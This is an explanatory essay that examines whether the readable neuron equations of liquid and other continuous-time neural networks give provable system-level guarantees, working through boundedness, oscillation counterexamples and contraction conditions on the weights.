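# Do transparent neuron equations make continuous-time neural networks verifiable?

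## Continuous-time networks and the guarantees people want from them

The internal state of a continuous-time neural network changes according to differential equations instead of in fixed layers or steps. Researchers use such networks for data that arrive as a stream, such as sensor readings, hospital records or images from a car's camera. The idea is nearly as old as machine learning. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (Razzaq, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) traces it from the equations that Hodgkin and Huxley wrote for the nerve impulse to "liquid" networks, which a group from MIT and two Austrian institutes introduced in 2020.

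Each neuron in a liquid network obeys a one-line equation with terms borrowed from neurobiology. The designers argue that people can therefore understand what the network does, and they present this as a safety benefit. Their argument rests on component transparency, which means that a person knows each neuron's equation and parameters and can read them separately. An engineer or regulator usually wants a system-level guarantee, which is a proved statement about how the whole network, or the network together with the machine it controls, behaves under stated conditions. It is an open question whether component transparency provides such a guarantee, and whether it still does as the network grows.

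### One leaky neuron and three models

A differential equation gives the rate at which a quantity changes. The simplest neuron of this kind is the leaky integrator:

$$\tau \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + u$$

Here $x$ is the neuron's activity, $u$ is the signal coming in, and $\tau$ is the time constant, which sets how quickly the neuron responds. The term $-x$ is the leak: with no signal, the activity drains away to zero. The number $x$ is also the neuron's state, meaning that its present value and the future inputs together fix everything that happens next. If $u$ stays constant, the equation has an exact solution:

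$$x(t) = u + \big(x(0) - u\big)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

With $\tau$ = 0.5 seconds, $u = 1$ and a starting activity of zero, the activity reaches 0.63 after 0.5 seconds, 0.86 after 1 second and 0.95 after 1.5 seconds. This curve is called a trajectory. Each starting state has its own trajectory, and here they all approach the same value. *Nonlinear dynamics in neuromorphic photonic networks* (2024) points out that a layer of such neurons is stable for any parameter values, provided that the neurons do not feed back on one another.

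Most useful networks do have feedback. In a continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CT-RNN, each neuron decays towards rest while the others drive it through a fixed nonlinearity. In the form that Beer (2021), in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, uses, with the sum written out, neuron $i$ of $n$ obeys

$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\,\sigma(y_j + b_j) + I_i$$

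The state of neuron $i$ is $y_i$ and its time constant is $\tau_i$. The weight $w_{ij}$ sets how strongly neuron $j$ acts on neuron $i$, $b_j$ is a bias that shifts the point at which neuron $j$ becomes active, and $I_i$ is the external input. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The state of the network is the list of all $n$ neuron states, so its state dimension, the number of variables needed to describe it at one instant, is $n$.

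A liquid time-constant network (LTC) changes one thing: each neuron's speed of response depends on its current inputs. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, start from the leak and add a synaptic term that draws the state $x$ towards a value $A$ with strength $f$, which gives $dx/dt = -x/\tau + f\cdot(A - x)$. Collecting the terms in $x$ produces the published equation:

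$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\left[\frac{1}{\tau} + f(x, I, t, \theta)\right]x + f(x, I, t, \theta)\,A$$

Now $x$ stands for the states of all the neurons and $I$ for the inputs. The function $f$ is itself a small neural network, in the simplest case a single layer, with trained parameters $\theta$; $\tau$ and $A$ hold one trained number per neuron. Because $f$ multiplies $x$, it also changes how fast a neuron responds, giving it an effective time constant of $\tau/(1+\tau f)$. A neuron with a $\tau$ of one second responds on a scale of one second when $f$ is zero and a fifth of a second when $f$ is 4 per second. Hasani and colleagues prove that each neuron's state and time constant stay within finite limits.

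Two different equations go by the name LTC, and a bound proved for one does not automatically hold for the other. In the original, activity at the synapses can only shorten the time constant. The survey by Razzaq and colleagues instead writes the liquid time constant as a base value plus a learned term, so a positive learned coefficient lengthens it.

The neural ODE imposes the least structure. ("ODE" stands for ordinary differential equation.) In this model a neural network computes the rate of change of the state, and the output is read from the solution. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, arrived at it from residual networks, in which every layer adds a correction to the state it receives. With more and more layers and smaller and smaller corrections, the stack turns into

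$$\frac{dh(t)}{dt} = f(h(t), t, \theta)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $f$ is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, the input supplies $h(0)$, and a numerical solver computes the output $h(T)$ at a chosen time $T$. There need be no leak here, and no term that belongs to one neuron in particular. Each variable's rate of change comes out of the whole of $f$, so component transparency is weakest in this model. Razzaq and colleagues place LTCs between CT-RNNs and neural ODEs in expressive power.

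### What the designers claim

The claim that these networks can be understood came with the first driving results. Hasani said in MIT CSAIL's 2020 announcement, *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". In MIT News' *"Liquid" machine-learning system adapts to changing conditions* (2021), he called the liquid network "more interpretable" and gave the aim as "fewer but richer nodes". By 2022 the case for the networks also included safety. Daniela Rus, who directs the MIT laboratory, described a faster version of the models as explainable in MIT EECS's *Solving brain dynamics gives rise to flexible machine-learning models* and added, "They open the way to trustworthy machine learning for safety-critical applications." She goes further in her interview in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, where she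 describes turning the output of the 19-neuron driving model into a decision tree that people can follow, and sees this as a move towards machine learning that is "auditable and certifiable".

Others have taken up parts of the claim. Sriram Sankaranarayanan, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado who was not on the team, said in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover a More Flexible Approach to Machine Learning* that stability is "baked into these systems by their sheer structure". *Accuracy, Memory Efficiency and Generalization*, a 2025 review by Zong, Bierly and colleagues, still lists sparsely wired liquid networks as compact, interpretable and robust. The designers have sometimes been more cautious. After the 2023 drone flights, Hasani said in MIT News' *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks* that harder reasoning problems have to be tested before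 anyone can safely deploy such systems.

In the driving system, the camera image passes through a convolutional network, a conventional image-processing network, before it reaches the 19 neurons. The complete system has 75,000 trainable parameters, according to MIT CSAIL. A cell-by-cell reading of the 19 neurons therefore doesn't explain how the much less readable convolutional network selects the features of the road they receive. The decision tree is a second model fitted to the network's outputs, so a proof about the tree holds for the network only as far as the two agree.

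In 2023 the driving results reached a wider audience, and some readers naturally inferred that a controller this small is readable, which would make it possible to certify its safety in high-stakes uses. Sceptics replied that fewer neurons need not be easier to read. If a handful of neurons performs a task that used to take thousands, each handles more of the computation, and one neuron may represent several unrelated concepts at once. I think this is the right worry to start from, and Hasani's own phrase suggests it, since one would expect richer nodes to be harder to interpret. The family also includes much larger models. Razzaq and colleagues note that the liquid-inspired LFM2 models range from 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters.

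### Three meanings of transparency

"Transparent" can mean that the equation is available, that its terms have a physical meaning, or that a person can predict what the neuron will do. An equation can be transparent in one of these senses but not in the others.

Availability is the least demanding. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses a similar idea when it counts a model as algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. (Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had instead used the term for an understanding of the training algorithm.) Availability does not distinguish liquid networks from ordinary deep networks, because anyone who has an ordinary network's weights can also write down every operation it performs. If liquid networks have a special claim to be verifiable, it must rest on something more than availability.

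The LTC equation looks strongest on physical meaning. Its leak corresponds to the leakage conductance of a cell that does not fire spikes, and $f\cdot(A-x)$ corresponds to the current through the cell's synapses. But Hasani and colleagues call the relation to biology loose, and the numbers in a trained network come from fitting data, not from measuring a cell. Lipton gives a more general warning about models whose parts each have an intuitive explanation, a property he calls decomposability. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity, so someone who reads that weight in isolation can misinterpret it.

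Predicting behaviour is harder still. Take a neuron that excites itself, $dx/dt = -x + w\tanh(x)$. With $w = 0.5$, the activity always dies away. With $w = 2$, it ends near $1.9$ or $-1.9$, depending on the sign it started with. Anyone can work this out by sketching two curves and seeing where they cross. But Beer's earlier work showed that a CT-RNN with just two neurons may come to rest, oscillate forever, or hold either of two resting states, depending on its parameters. The driving controller has 19 neurons and 253 synapses. Lipton's test for this kind of transparency, simulatability, is whether a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time, and he observes that even linear models fail it when they are large enough. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) states that a model people can explain part by part must also be self-contained enough for a human to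 reason about it as a whole.

Neuroscientists have encountered the same problem. In *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) consider artificial networks for which the researcher knows the full wiring, every neuron's dynamics, the learning rule and the full training history. They still treat it as an open question what it would mean to understand how such a network computes.

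### Guarantees, from weak to strong

Someone can prove a guarantee about a network without understanding it in this richer sense, but they must state exactly what they are proving, including the starting states, the inputs and the time horizon (how long the guarantee holds). The guarantees below are ordered roughly from weak to strong, by how much each would be worth to a user, so a later guarantee does not always imply the earlier ones.

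The weakest guarantee is a bounded state, meaning that no neuron's activity ever leaves a finite range. Ideally, it holds for every possible input and all future time, given a specified set of starting states, normally those already inside the range. This rules out numerical explosion but little else. For example, a car can leave the road even if its steering command always stays between full left and full right.

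Settling is a more informative property. It means that, over an unlimited horizon and normally with constant inputs, the state approaches an equilibrium, a value at which it no longer changes. The starting state matters because a network may have several equilibria. The set of starting states from which the network settles at a given equilibrium is that equilibrium's region of attraction. For changing inputs, the corresponding property is contraction, which means that any two trajectories with the same input approach each other at an exponential rate. Neither property guarantees that the network settles anywhere desirable.

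The main guarantee people want from a controller is usually that the system avoids a set of bad states, such as positions off the road. Stating this guarantee requires a set of starting states, a set of permitted inputs or disturbances, the set of bad states, and a time horizon $T$. If any of these is vague, the guarantee has no definite meaning. For example, a car shown to be safe for two seconds when it starts in the middle of its lane on a dry road may still leave the road in the third second, or immediately on ice.

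A network is robust if, whenever the inputs to two runs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ throughout the horizon, the outputs differ by at most $\delta$, though both outputs may be wrong. To state this guarantee, one must specify the reference inputs, how differences are measured (a small change to every pixel differs from a large change to a few), and whether both runs begin in the same state.

The public would like the last guarantee, that the system does its task correctly. Proving this requires a mathematical definition of success and a proof that covers every starting state and input that can arise in service, over the whole period of use. For lane keeping from a camera, nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the images a road can produce. Lipton suggests that people ask for interpretability when the formal objective fails to capture what they care about. If he is right, the demand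 for readable networks is strongest where there is no specification to verify them against.

### How a proof of safety works

Of these guarantees, avoiding bad states has the most developed vocabulary. The reachable set is all the states a system can be in at a given time, starting from any state in a given set. If a car may start anywhere inside a small rectangle on a road, its reachable set at two seconds covers everywhere it could be by then. This set is usually too complicated to compute exactly, so the verifier draws a larger box around it. The box is called an over-approximation because it may also include states that cannot occur. If the boxes for every moment up to the time horizon stay clear of a ditch beside the road, the car will stay out of the ditch for that period.

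If a box touches the ditch, the car may be unsafe, or the box may be too large. *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* (2023) therefore treats an overlap as a failure to guarantee safety, not as proof of danger. *Power System CBFs* (2026), on controllers for electricity networks, describes its certificate as "sound and one-sided" for this reason. A sound verifier never declares an unsafe system safe, but it may fail to certify a safe one.

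The network's steering command moves the car, which changes the camera image, which in turn changes the next command. A controller and the machine it controls, each acting on the other and treated as one system, form a closed loop. A bound on the network alone does not determine what this loop will do, so a proof about the loop needs equations for the car as well as for the neurons.

A small calculation shows what we can prove by analysing neurons separately. If the leaky neuron has a time constant of one second, starts between 0 and 0.2, and receives an input that varies between 0.8 and 1, then its activity never exceeds 1 and lies between 0.51 and 0.71 after one second. This is a complete safety proof, done by hand. If two such neurons have the same start and the same input, and the steering command is the difference between them, the command is always zero. But someone who knows only the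 two separate ranges has to allow for a difference of up to 0.2 in either direction, because the ranges, though exact, don't include the fact that the neurons move together.

The equations in the proof must also be the ones the computer runs. This is one of the main concerns of *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for verifying neural networks in the proof assistant Lean. It is a particular difficulty for continuous-time networks because a computer only approximates their solutions. Chen and colleagues note that changing the solver's error tolerance changes the behaviour of a neural ODE. The faster liquid models that Rus praised in 2022 replace the differential equation with a closed-form approximation, so a theorem about the original equation applies to them only with a bound on the approximation error.

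None of these calculations can begin without the equations, so this kind of verification requires transparency, in the sense that the equations are available. There is good reason to doubt that this is enough. Funahashi and Nakamura proved in 1993 that a sufficiently large CT-RNN can follow the trajectories of any smooth dynamical system as closely as one likes for a finite time. Beer takes this to mean that CT-RNNs can serve as building blocks for any desired dynamics, but the theorem also covers undesired dynamics. Any smooth misbehaviour can be approximated by some network of neurons with readable equations, so a guarantee against misbehaviour has to draw on the particular weights and wiring, not just the form of the neuron's equation.

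## What is proved about a single neuron

A liquid neuron's equation alone is enough to bound its state. Each synapse pulls the neuron towards a fixed value, so the other neurons cannot push it past the most extreme of those values. Hasani and colleagues give two theorems of this kind for the LTC, one bounding how fast a neuron responds and one bounding how far its state can go. Both rest on assumptions that are easy to miss, and both are weaker than the paper's term "stability" might suggest.

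### The time constant

In the LTC equation, the bracket $1/\tau_i + f$ multiplies the state of neuron $i$. The theorem assumes that $f$ is a sigmoid, with values between 0 and 1, multiplied by a positive weight $W_i$. The bracket then lies between $1/\tau_i$ and $1/\tau_i + W_i$, and taking reciprocals gives the range of the effective time constant:

$$\frac{\tau_i}{1+\tau_i W_i} \;\le\; \tau_{\text{sys},i} \;\le\; \tau_i$$

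(In the paper's appendix, the last line of the proof for the lower limit has 1 in the numerator instead of $\tau_i$. The theorem itself has it right.)

A neuron with $\tau = 2$ seconds, $f$ between 0 and 3 per second, and $A = 1$ has an effective time constant between 2/7 (about 0.286) and 2 seconds. Synaptic activity can therefore make it respond up to seven times faster.

A neuron's time constant comes from the coefficient in front of the state. It equals the time the neuron takes to settle only while $f$ stays constant, and feedback can make the two very different. The CT-RNN neuron $dx/dt = -x + 0.99\tanh(x)$ has a time constant of one second, but its self-excitation almost cancels its leak, so a small disturbance takes about 69 seconds to halve. Bounds on every neuron's time constant therefore don't bound the network's response time.

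### The state

The other theorem bounds the state of neuron $i$ over a finite interval from 0 to $T$:

$$m_i \le x_i(t) \le M_i, \qquad \text{where } M_i = \max(0, A_i^{\max}) \text{ and } m_i = \min(0, A_i^{\min})$$

Here $A_i^{\min}$ and $A_i^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values towards which the neuron's synapses pull it. If it has a single $A$, the two coincide. To prove the bound, one checks the sign of the derivative at each edge. Drop the subscripts and put the upper edge, $x = M$, into the equation:

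$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{M}{\tau} + f\cdot(A - M)$$

At the upper edge, the leak term cannot be positive because $M$ is at least zero, and the synaptic term cannot be positive because $f$ is positive and $A$ is at most $M$. So the state cannot be rising there. At the lower edge, neither term can be negative, so the state cannot be falling.

Hasani and colleagues finish the proof by replacing the derivative with one small time step, which is an approximation. A little algebra makes the argument exact:

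$$\frac{d(x-M)}{dt} \;\le\; -\left(\frac{1}{\tau}+f\right)(x-M)$$

Any excess over $M$ therefore shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-t/\tau}$, and a state that starts below $M$ never crosses it. This form of the bound holds for all future time, not just up to $T$. It also shows that the neuron must start inside its interval, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. If the example neuron starts at 5 and receives no input, it takes 3.2 seconds to fall below 1.

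Once the example neuron's state is between 0 and 1, it stays there. Its actual upper limit is slightly lower, since even with $f$ fixed at 3 the state settles at 3/3.5, or 0.857. The theorem doesn't give this tighter limit because its proof uses only the sign of $f$, not its size. For the same reason, the theorem holds however large the inputs grow, however many other neurons there are, and however they behave.

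The bound holds for the computed network too, if the solver is the right one. Hasani and colleagues designed a solver whose update is

$$x(t+\Delta t) = \frac{x(t) + \Delta t\, f A}{1 + \Delta t\,(1/\tau + f)}$$

When $f$ is positive, this is a weighted average of the old state, zero and $A$, so the state stays in its interval whatever the step size. The explicit Euler method can leave the interval. With $f = 3$ and a step of one second, it takes the example neuron from 0 to 3 and then to −4.5. Hasani and colleagues list the choice of solver among the model's limitations.

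*Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper from the same group, proves the same interval for a neuron's state in biological terms, with a resting potential in place of zero. Its networks may also contain electrical synapses, which pull a neuron towards its neighbour's present state instead of a fixed value. The bound covers only chemical synapses. With an electrical synapse, a neighbour at 5 could pull a neuron above its own upper bound of 1.

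### If $f$ can be negative

Both theorems need $f$ to be positive. Yet when Hasani and colleagues set out their algorithm, they allow any activation function and give tanh as the example, which takes values down to −1. Suppose the input holds $f$ at −0.9 in the neuron with $\tau = 2$ and $A = 1$. The equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 0.4x - 0.9$$

The state starts at zero, immediately drops below its supposed lower bound, and is near −120 after ten seconds. The formula for the effective time constant gives −2.5 seconds, and a negative time constant means exponential growth.

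With tanh, the state can explode, but it stays finite if $\tau$ is less than one second, because the leak is then stronger than anything tanh can subtract from it. The interval does change. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $A = 1$, it runs from −1 to 1/3 instead of from 0 to 1. The failure is milder with a ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. The state remains bounded, but the ReLU's output has no upper limit, so the effective time constant can come arbitrarily close to zero.

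The designers' own software avoids the problem. In the library code that Lechner and Hasani (2022) published, the synapses are sigmoids, and training cannot make the weights, leaks or capacitances negative. Here component transparency works as its advocates hope, because anyone can confirm the assumption by reading a few lines of code and so obtain a theorem about every neuron in the network.

### What "state stability" means

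Hasani and colleagues call the bound on the state "state stability" and explain that a network's outputs "never explode even if their inputs grow to infinity". Engineers sometimes use "stable" to mean bounded, which is what the theorem proves. Boundedness is the weakest of the guarantees described earlier, and a bounded state need not settle.

Later papers repeat the word "stable", which sounds stronger than "bounded". Putra, Abdul Rauf and Shafique (2026), in *MTLiquid*, build a liquid network that predicts death and sepsis in intensive-care patients. They note that the coefficient governing the LTC's decay is negative for all inputs, and infer "bounded and stable state trajectories". *Deep Sequence Modeling with Quantum Dynamics* (2026) also attributes the stability of liquid networks to the sign of the decay term, but notes that their weight matrices are unconstrained. The sign of the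 decay term is enough to keep the states bounded, but whether the network settles depends on those unconstrained weights.

In *Liquid-Graph Time-Constant Network for Multi-Agent Systems Control*, Marino, Pacchierotti and Robuffo Giordano (2024) adapt the LTC to teams of robots that exchange messages, and they prove boundedness and contraction separately. They show that each state stays between −1 and 1 if it starts there. Their contraction theorem requires a further inequality that limits how strongly the robots' states act on one another through $f$. Razzaq and colleagues credit one of the LTC's successors with better damping of oscillations, which also suggests that bounded states do not necessarily settle by themselves.

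### Two networks that differ by one sign

Two small networks show how far apart boundedness and settling can be. They are simple enough to analyse by hand. Network A is

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + 2\tanh x - 2\tanh y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y + 2\tanh x + 2\tanh y$$

and network B is the same except for one sign:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + 2\tanh x + 2\tanh y, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y + 2\tanh x + 2\tanh y$$

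These networks are CT-RNNs, and the edge-of-the-interval argument works for them too. Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the two driving terms together have magnitude at most 4. When a coordinate is more than 4 from zero, the leak term outweighs them and moves it back toward zero. Each coordinate in both networks therefore ends up within 4 of zero, wherever it starts, so neuron-level analysis can't be used to distinguish the two networks.

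Network A has only one equilibrium, at the origin. At any equilibrium, subtracting one equation from the other gives $y - x = 4\tanh y$. If $x$ and $y$ were both positive, $y$ would be larger than $x$, so $2\tanh x - 2\tanh y$ would be negative. But this expression must equal $x$, which is positive. The other combinations of signs lead to similar contradictions.

Close to the origin, $\tanh x$ is nearly equal to $x$, so the network behaves like the linear system $dx/dt = x - 2y$, $dy/dt = 2x + y$. Its eigenvalues, the numbers that give its rates of growth and rotation, are $1 \pm 2i$. Because the real part is positive, any small displacement grows by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time, and the imaginary part makes it spiral. The state cannot settle at the origin, which is the only resting point, and it cannot leave the box. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, which applies to systems with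 two variables, the state must therefore approach a closed loop and go round it for ever, unless it starts at exactly (0, 0). Numerically, each neuron swings between about −2.5 and 2.5 roughly once every seven time units.

Network B is easier to analyze. Subtracting its equations gives $d(x-y)/dt = -(x-y)$, so the two neurons converge on a common value $s$, which then obeys $ds/dt = -s + 4\tanh s$. This equation has resting points at 3.997, −3.997 and zero, and the one at zero is unstable. The network settles near (4, 4) if $x + y$ starts positive and near (−4, −4) if it starts negative. It approaches the origin only if $x + y$ starts at exactly zero.

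Suppose now that $y$ is a steering command, with 4 meaning hard left and −4 hard right. Under network A the car weaves from side to side for ever. Under network B it turns hard to one side and stays there. The equation of neuron $y$ is identical in the two networks, symbol for symbol, so an auditor who understood it perfectly could not say which of these the car would do. The difference comes from a sign in the equation of the other neuron, and even that sign has an effect only through the loop that the two neurons form. (B settles because its wiring is symmetric, which is a fact about a pair of connections and not about a neuron.)

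Such behaviour is common in small networks. *Excitatory-Inhibitory Neural Network*, course notes from Brown University, analyses a similar pair of neurons whose state never leaves the square from −0.5 to 0.5. The notes vary one weight, the strength $a$ with which the excitatory neuron drives itself. The network settles at the centre of the square at $a = 2$, oscillates at $a = 7$, and settles near one of two opposite corners at $a = 15$. It still oscillates at $a = 14.215$ but settles near a corner at $a = 14.225$, a value less than 0.1 per cent higher. The square is the same throughout, so the neuron-level bound does not show whether the network will oscillate or settle.

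*Bifurcations of a neural network model with symmetry* (2022) proves for a related two-variable tanh system that an oscillation exists whenever the gain, the steepness of the nonlinearity, exceeds a threshold. *Nonlinear dynamics in neuromorphic photonic networks* describes a similar dependence on parameters in detailed simulations of a two-neuron optical circuit. Depending on its weights, the circuit either oscillates or settles into a state where one neuron is active and suppresses the other.

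### The same oscillation in a liquid network

Networks A and B are CT-RNNs, and the liquid time constant does not supply the damping they lack. The following network has the form used in the 2018 paper and in the library code, with resting potentials of 0 and −4 and synapses that pull towards 10 or −10. As before, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + 0.4\,\sigma(2x)(10 - x) + 0.4\,\sigma(2y)(-10 - x)$$

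$$\frac{dy}{dt} = (-4 - y) + 0.4\,\sigma(2x)(10 - y) + 0.4\,\sigma(2y)(10 - y)$$

Every weight is positive, so both LTC bounds apply. The effective time constants lie between 0.556 and 1, and the bounds confine $x$ to the range from −10 to 10 and $y$ to the range from −4 to 10. Substituting $2 + 2\tanh x$ for $4\sigma(2x)$ turns the equations back into those of network A, except that a factor that varies between 1 and 1.8 now multiplies both leaks. The origin is still the only equilibrium, by the same argument about signs, and its eigenvalues are now $0.6 \pm 2i$. The extra leak reduces the growth rate from 1 to 0.6, which is still positive, so this liquid network also oscillates for ever. Its decay coefficient is always negative, which Putra and colleagues took to ensure stable trajectories.

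### A box for any number of neurons

With $n$ liquid neurons, the bounds on the state combine into an $n$-dimensional box, with one interval for each neuron. The box is defined by $2n$ numbers, or 38 for the 19-neuron driving controller, and each number is computed from the parameters of a single neuron. The transparency of individual neurons is therefore enough to bound the state of the whole network, for every input and for all time. This holds for a network of any size, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

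A bound on the state is also useful for proving other properties. Marino and colleagues need theirs to prove contraction, because it limits how large one of the terms in the calculation can become. A bound also helps a verifier that has to search through a network's possible states, because it confines them to a finite region.

The box does not restrict the kind of motion inside it. A third theorem by Hasani and colleagues extends Funahashi and Nakamura's result from CT-RNNs to LTCs. A liquid network may therefore settle, oscillate or switch between resting states, and knowing the sides of the box does not help determine which.

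A bound on an output neuron's state also bounds the command it produces, because the code by Lechner and Hasani multiplies the state by one learned number and adds another. For example, if the state lies between 0 and 1, a multiplier of 2 and an offset of −1 produce commands between −1 and 1. If −1 means hard right and 1 means hard left, this bound allows every steering command the car can carry out.

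## Conditions on the wiring that make a whole network settle

Networks A and B differ only in the sign of one weight, so a theorem that distinguishes them has to refer to the weights. Several such theorems exist, some for networks of any size. Each assumes something about how the neurons are connected, so its usefulness depends on whether a trained network meets that assumption.

### Symmetric weights and a falling energy

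The oldest assumption is symmetry: neuron $j$ acts on neuron $i$ exactly as strongly as $i$ acts on $j$. Take a network with constant inputs $u_i$ and outputs $v_i = \tanh x_i$:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + \sum_j W_{ij}v_j + u_i, \qquad W_{ij} = W_{ji}$$

In 1984 John Hopfield gave networks of this kind an energy, a single number calculated from the whole state:

$$E = -\frac12\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}v_iv_j - \sum_i u_iv_i + \sum_i\int_0^{v_i}\operatorname{artanh}(s)\,ds$$

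To see why $E$ falls, differentiate it with respect to one output, $v_i$. The double sum contains $v_i$ as a first factor and again as a second factor, so it contributes $-\frac12\sum_j (W_{ij}+W_{ji})v_j$. With symmetric weights this equals $-\sum_j W_{ij}v_j$. The integral contributes $\operatorname{artanh} v_i$, which is $x_i$. The total is the neuron's own equation with its sign reversed:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial v_i} = x_i - \sum_j W_{ij}v_j - u_i = -\frac{dx_i}{dt}$$

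Since $v_i$ changes at the rate $(1-v_i^2)\,dx_i/dt$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = -\sum_i (1-v_i^2)\left(\frac{dx_i}{dt}\right)^2$$

Every output lies strictly between −1 and 1, so the energy $E$ falls whenever any neuron is still changing. The network therefore cannot oscillate, because returning to an earlier state would mean returning to an earlier, higher energy. $E$ also cannot fall for ever, because the outputs are bounded, so the network must approach its resting points. A function that falls along every trajectory in this way is called a Lyapunov function.

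In network B, the energy is zero at the unstable resting point in the middle and about −2.61 at each of the two stable ones. In network A, the weights between the neurons are −2 and 2, which cancel in the double sum. The loop that causes the oscillation therefore does not appear in $E$, and the proof fails.

Cohen and Grossberg had proved a more general version in 1983. It allows each neuron's rate of change to carry an extra positive factor that depends on its own state, since such a factor alters the speed of the descent and not its direction. This is enough to cover a special kind of liquid network. Suppose that every synapse onto neuron $i$ pulls it towards the same positive value $A_i$:

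$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = (A_i - x_i)\left[-\frac{x_i}{\tau_i(A_i - x_i)} + \sum_j w_{ij}\,\sigma(x_j)\right]$$

A neuron that starts between 0 and $A_i$ stays below $A_i$, so the factor in front is positive. If the weights are also symmetric ($w_{ij} = w_{ji}$), the network settles. But all its synapses are excitatory, which rules out most useful controllers.

Symmetry is also a strict condition. A 19-neuron network has 171 pairs of neurons, and training will not make the two weights between each pair equal unless the designer ties them.

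### Contraction

In 1998 Lohmiller and Slotine proposed comparing trajectories with one another instead of with a resting point. Consider two runs of a network with the same input and slightly different states. Their difference $\delta$ obeys $d\delta/dt = J\delta$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix whose entry $J_{ij}$ gives the effect of a small change in $x_j$ on the rate of change of $x_i$. Over a short time $h$, the difference becomes $(I + hJ)\delta$, so its length grows by a factor of at most $\|I + hJ\|$. The matrix measure turns this factor into a growth rate:

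$$\mu(J) = \lim_{h\to 0^+}\frac{\|I+hJ\| - 1}{h}$$

A matrix measure, unlike a norm, can be negative. If some positive constant $c$ satisfies $\mu(J) \le -c$ at every state, the network contracts with rate $c$, which means distances between trajectories shrink at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$.

The result depends on how one measures length. Suppose the distance between two states is the largest difference in any one neuron. The matrix measure is then the largest value, over all rows, of the diagonal entry plus the absolute values of the other entries. For the network $dx/dt = -x + W\tanh x$, the Jacobian is $-I + WD$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes of the tanh functions, each between 0 and 1. The worst slopes give

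$$\mu_\infty(J) \le -1 + \max_i\Big(\max(W_{ii},0) + \sum_{j\ne i}|W_{ij}|\Big)$$

The network therefore contracts if it passes the row-sum test: for every neuron, the absolute values of the incoming weights sum to less than 1. A negative weight from a neuron to itself counts as zero.

With Euclidean distance, $\mu_2(J)$ is at most $-1 + \|WD\|$, and $\|WD\|$ is at most $\|W\|$ whatever the slopes are. The network therefore contracts if $\|W\| < 1$, which is the norm test. The norm $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector.

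Both are easy to apply to a family that includes network A:

$$W = g\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Network A is the case $g = 2$. The absolute values in each row sum to $2g$, so the row-sum test certifies contraction for $g < 0.5$. The matrix rotates every vector by 45 degrees and stretches it by $\sqrt2\,g$, so the norm test certifies contraction for $g < 0.707$. The resting point at the origin has eigenvalues $-1 + g \pm gi$ and loses stability only at $g = 1$, where oscillation begins.

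The row-sum test can be applied one neuron at a time, because the equation of neuron $i$ contains all the weights in row $i$. If every neuron passes, the whole network contracts, so in a weakly connected network, reading the equations one by one does give a system-level guarantee. But the test uses only the sizes of the weights, so it gives the same result for networks A and B.

Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2021) develop general tests of this kind in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks*. They measure each neuron's state in its own unit and find the best units with a series of linear programs, which computers solve quickly even for large networks. They prove that it is enough to check two combinations of extreme slopes, rather than all 524,288 for a network of 19 neurons. A network that passes also keeps contracting after losing connections or whole neurons.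 Changing the units does not help in the example, where the limit stays at 0.5.

How much these tests miss depends on the size of the network. For 100 neurons whose weights are independent random numbers with mean zero, the row-sum test requires a standard deviation below about 0.01 and the norm test one below about 0.05, but the resting point at zero remains stable up to about 0.1. As the number of neurons $n$ grows, the norm test still falls short by a factor of about two, while the row-sum test's shortfall grows like $\sqrt n$.

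### Between the tests and the oscillation

Part of the gap in the two-neuron example arises because the norm test doesn't use the fact that the slope of tanh is never negative. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* to derive sharper conditions, written as matrix inequalities that a computer can solve. For two neurons, one can find the limit by hand. In the worst case, one neuron is saturated, with slope 0, and the other has slope 1. Then $\mu_2(J) = -1 + g(1+\sqrt2)/2$, which is negative for $g < 0.828$. No other fixed quadratic measure of distance gives a higher limit.

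An older result covers the rest of the gap, but only for constant inputs. Matsuoka proved in 1992 that a network of this form has one resting point, and reaches it from every starting state, if all eigenvalues of the symmetric part of its weights, $(W + W^T)/2$, are below 1. In the example, the symmetric part is $g$ times the identity matrix, so the network settles for every $g < 1$.

| Condition | Inputs covered | Range certified |
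|---|---|---|
| Row sums below 1 | any | $g < 0.5$ |
| Norm below 1 | any | $g < 0.707$ |
| Matrix inequality that uses the sign of the slopes | any | $g < 0.828$ |
| Symmetric part below 1 | constant | $g < 1$ |

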